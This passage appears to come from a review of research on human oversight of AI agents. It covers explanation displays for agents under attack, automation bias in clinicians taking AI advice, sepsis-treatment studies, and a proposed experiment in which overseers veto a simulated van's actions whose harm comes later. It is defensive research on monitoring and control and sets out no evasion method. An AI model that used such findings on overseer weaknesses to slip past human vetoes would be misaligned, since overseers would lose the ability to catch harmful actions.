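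Shefin and colleagues tested whether people understand displays of risk. Their 270 participants saw risk and reward estimates for single states, a graph of the whole policy, or the xSRL graph, which combines the two. They answered questions about what an agent under attack would do, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely:

| Display | Correct for unprotected agents | Correct for protected agents |
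|---|---|---|
| Risk and reward estimates | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Policy graph | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Both (xSRL) | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Adding risk estimates to the graph made no difference for the unprotected agents, which are the ones an overseer would most need to stop. Participants also had to identify the safer of two agents. Averaged over the three protected agents, 84% chose correctly with the policy graph, 81% with xSRL and 70% with the estimates alone. But participants had already watched videos in which the unprotected agent failed and the protected one succeeded, so they may not have needed any explanation. Every group saw an explanation, so the study can't show whether any of the explanations helped.

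### Relying too much on explanations

An explanation can also make people more willing to accept bad advice. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer as correct and ignore evidence against it or not look for any. In an experiment by Nagendran and colleagues (2023), people moved further towards a recommendation when it came with an explanation. Poor explanations moved them as much as good ones, so simply having one may have reassured them.

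Results from medical studies are mixed. In one, only 5 of 50 general practitioners rejected wrong advice about a skin problem. In a study of antidepressant choices, explanations didn't protect doctors from deliberately poor recommendations. But explanations made doctors who weren't specialists in the task more accurate at reading chest X-rays. Each of these tasks involves a single judgement about a patient, so the results may not predict how people would oversee an agent over many steps.

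More recent evidence shows that experts can improve on poor advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first tested an AI system on the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. Its recommendations were better overall than the treatment the patients had received, but significantly worse in complex cases. The team then gave 228 American critical-care doctors six complex decisions to make and one of three kinds of advice.

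Doctors who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, although the recommendation itself was right only 31.8% of the time. With less prescriptive advice, doctors chose the best treatment 42.9% of the time. The researchers suggest that even a weak recommendation made doctors reconsider their own assessment. If so, a definite proposal can help by giving an expert something specific to challenge.

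Earlier observations of doctors at work fit this account. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians made decisions about real sepsis cases with an AI system's help. HealthITAnalytics' *AI May Improve Clinician Decision-Making Within ICUs* reports that they variously ignored the advice, relied on it, considered it or negotiated with it. A plain veto leaves no room for negotiation, so an overseer who could tell the van to drive on but stop at the next open station might do better than one who can only say yes or no.

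### Vetoes of delayed harm

None of these studies measured how well people veto actions whose harm is delayed. The participants in the permission and hospital-ward experiments could refuse an action, but the researchers didn't compare decisions made with and without explanations. Anderson et al. and Madumal et al. made that comparison, but their participants couldn't stop the agent. The 2023 sepsis study also made the comparison, and its doctors were free to disagree, but the researchers had no way to tell which decisions were right.

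A simulated van would avoid that last problem, because researchers could run each trip both ways and see whether blocking would have helped. They could randomly assign overseers to receive no explanation, SHAP values, or a forecast for each action. The trips would need to include some where driving on is safe, some where it leads to an empty tank many steps later, and some where it is already too late to stop. The main result would be how many harmful and harmless actions each group blocked.

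Such an experiment would need about 350 independent decisions about harmful actions in each group to reliably detect an increase from 60% to 70% in the share of harmful actions blocked, and more if each person makes several decisions. Festor and colleagues had 76 decisions about unsafe doses in total.
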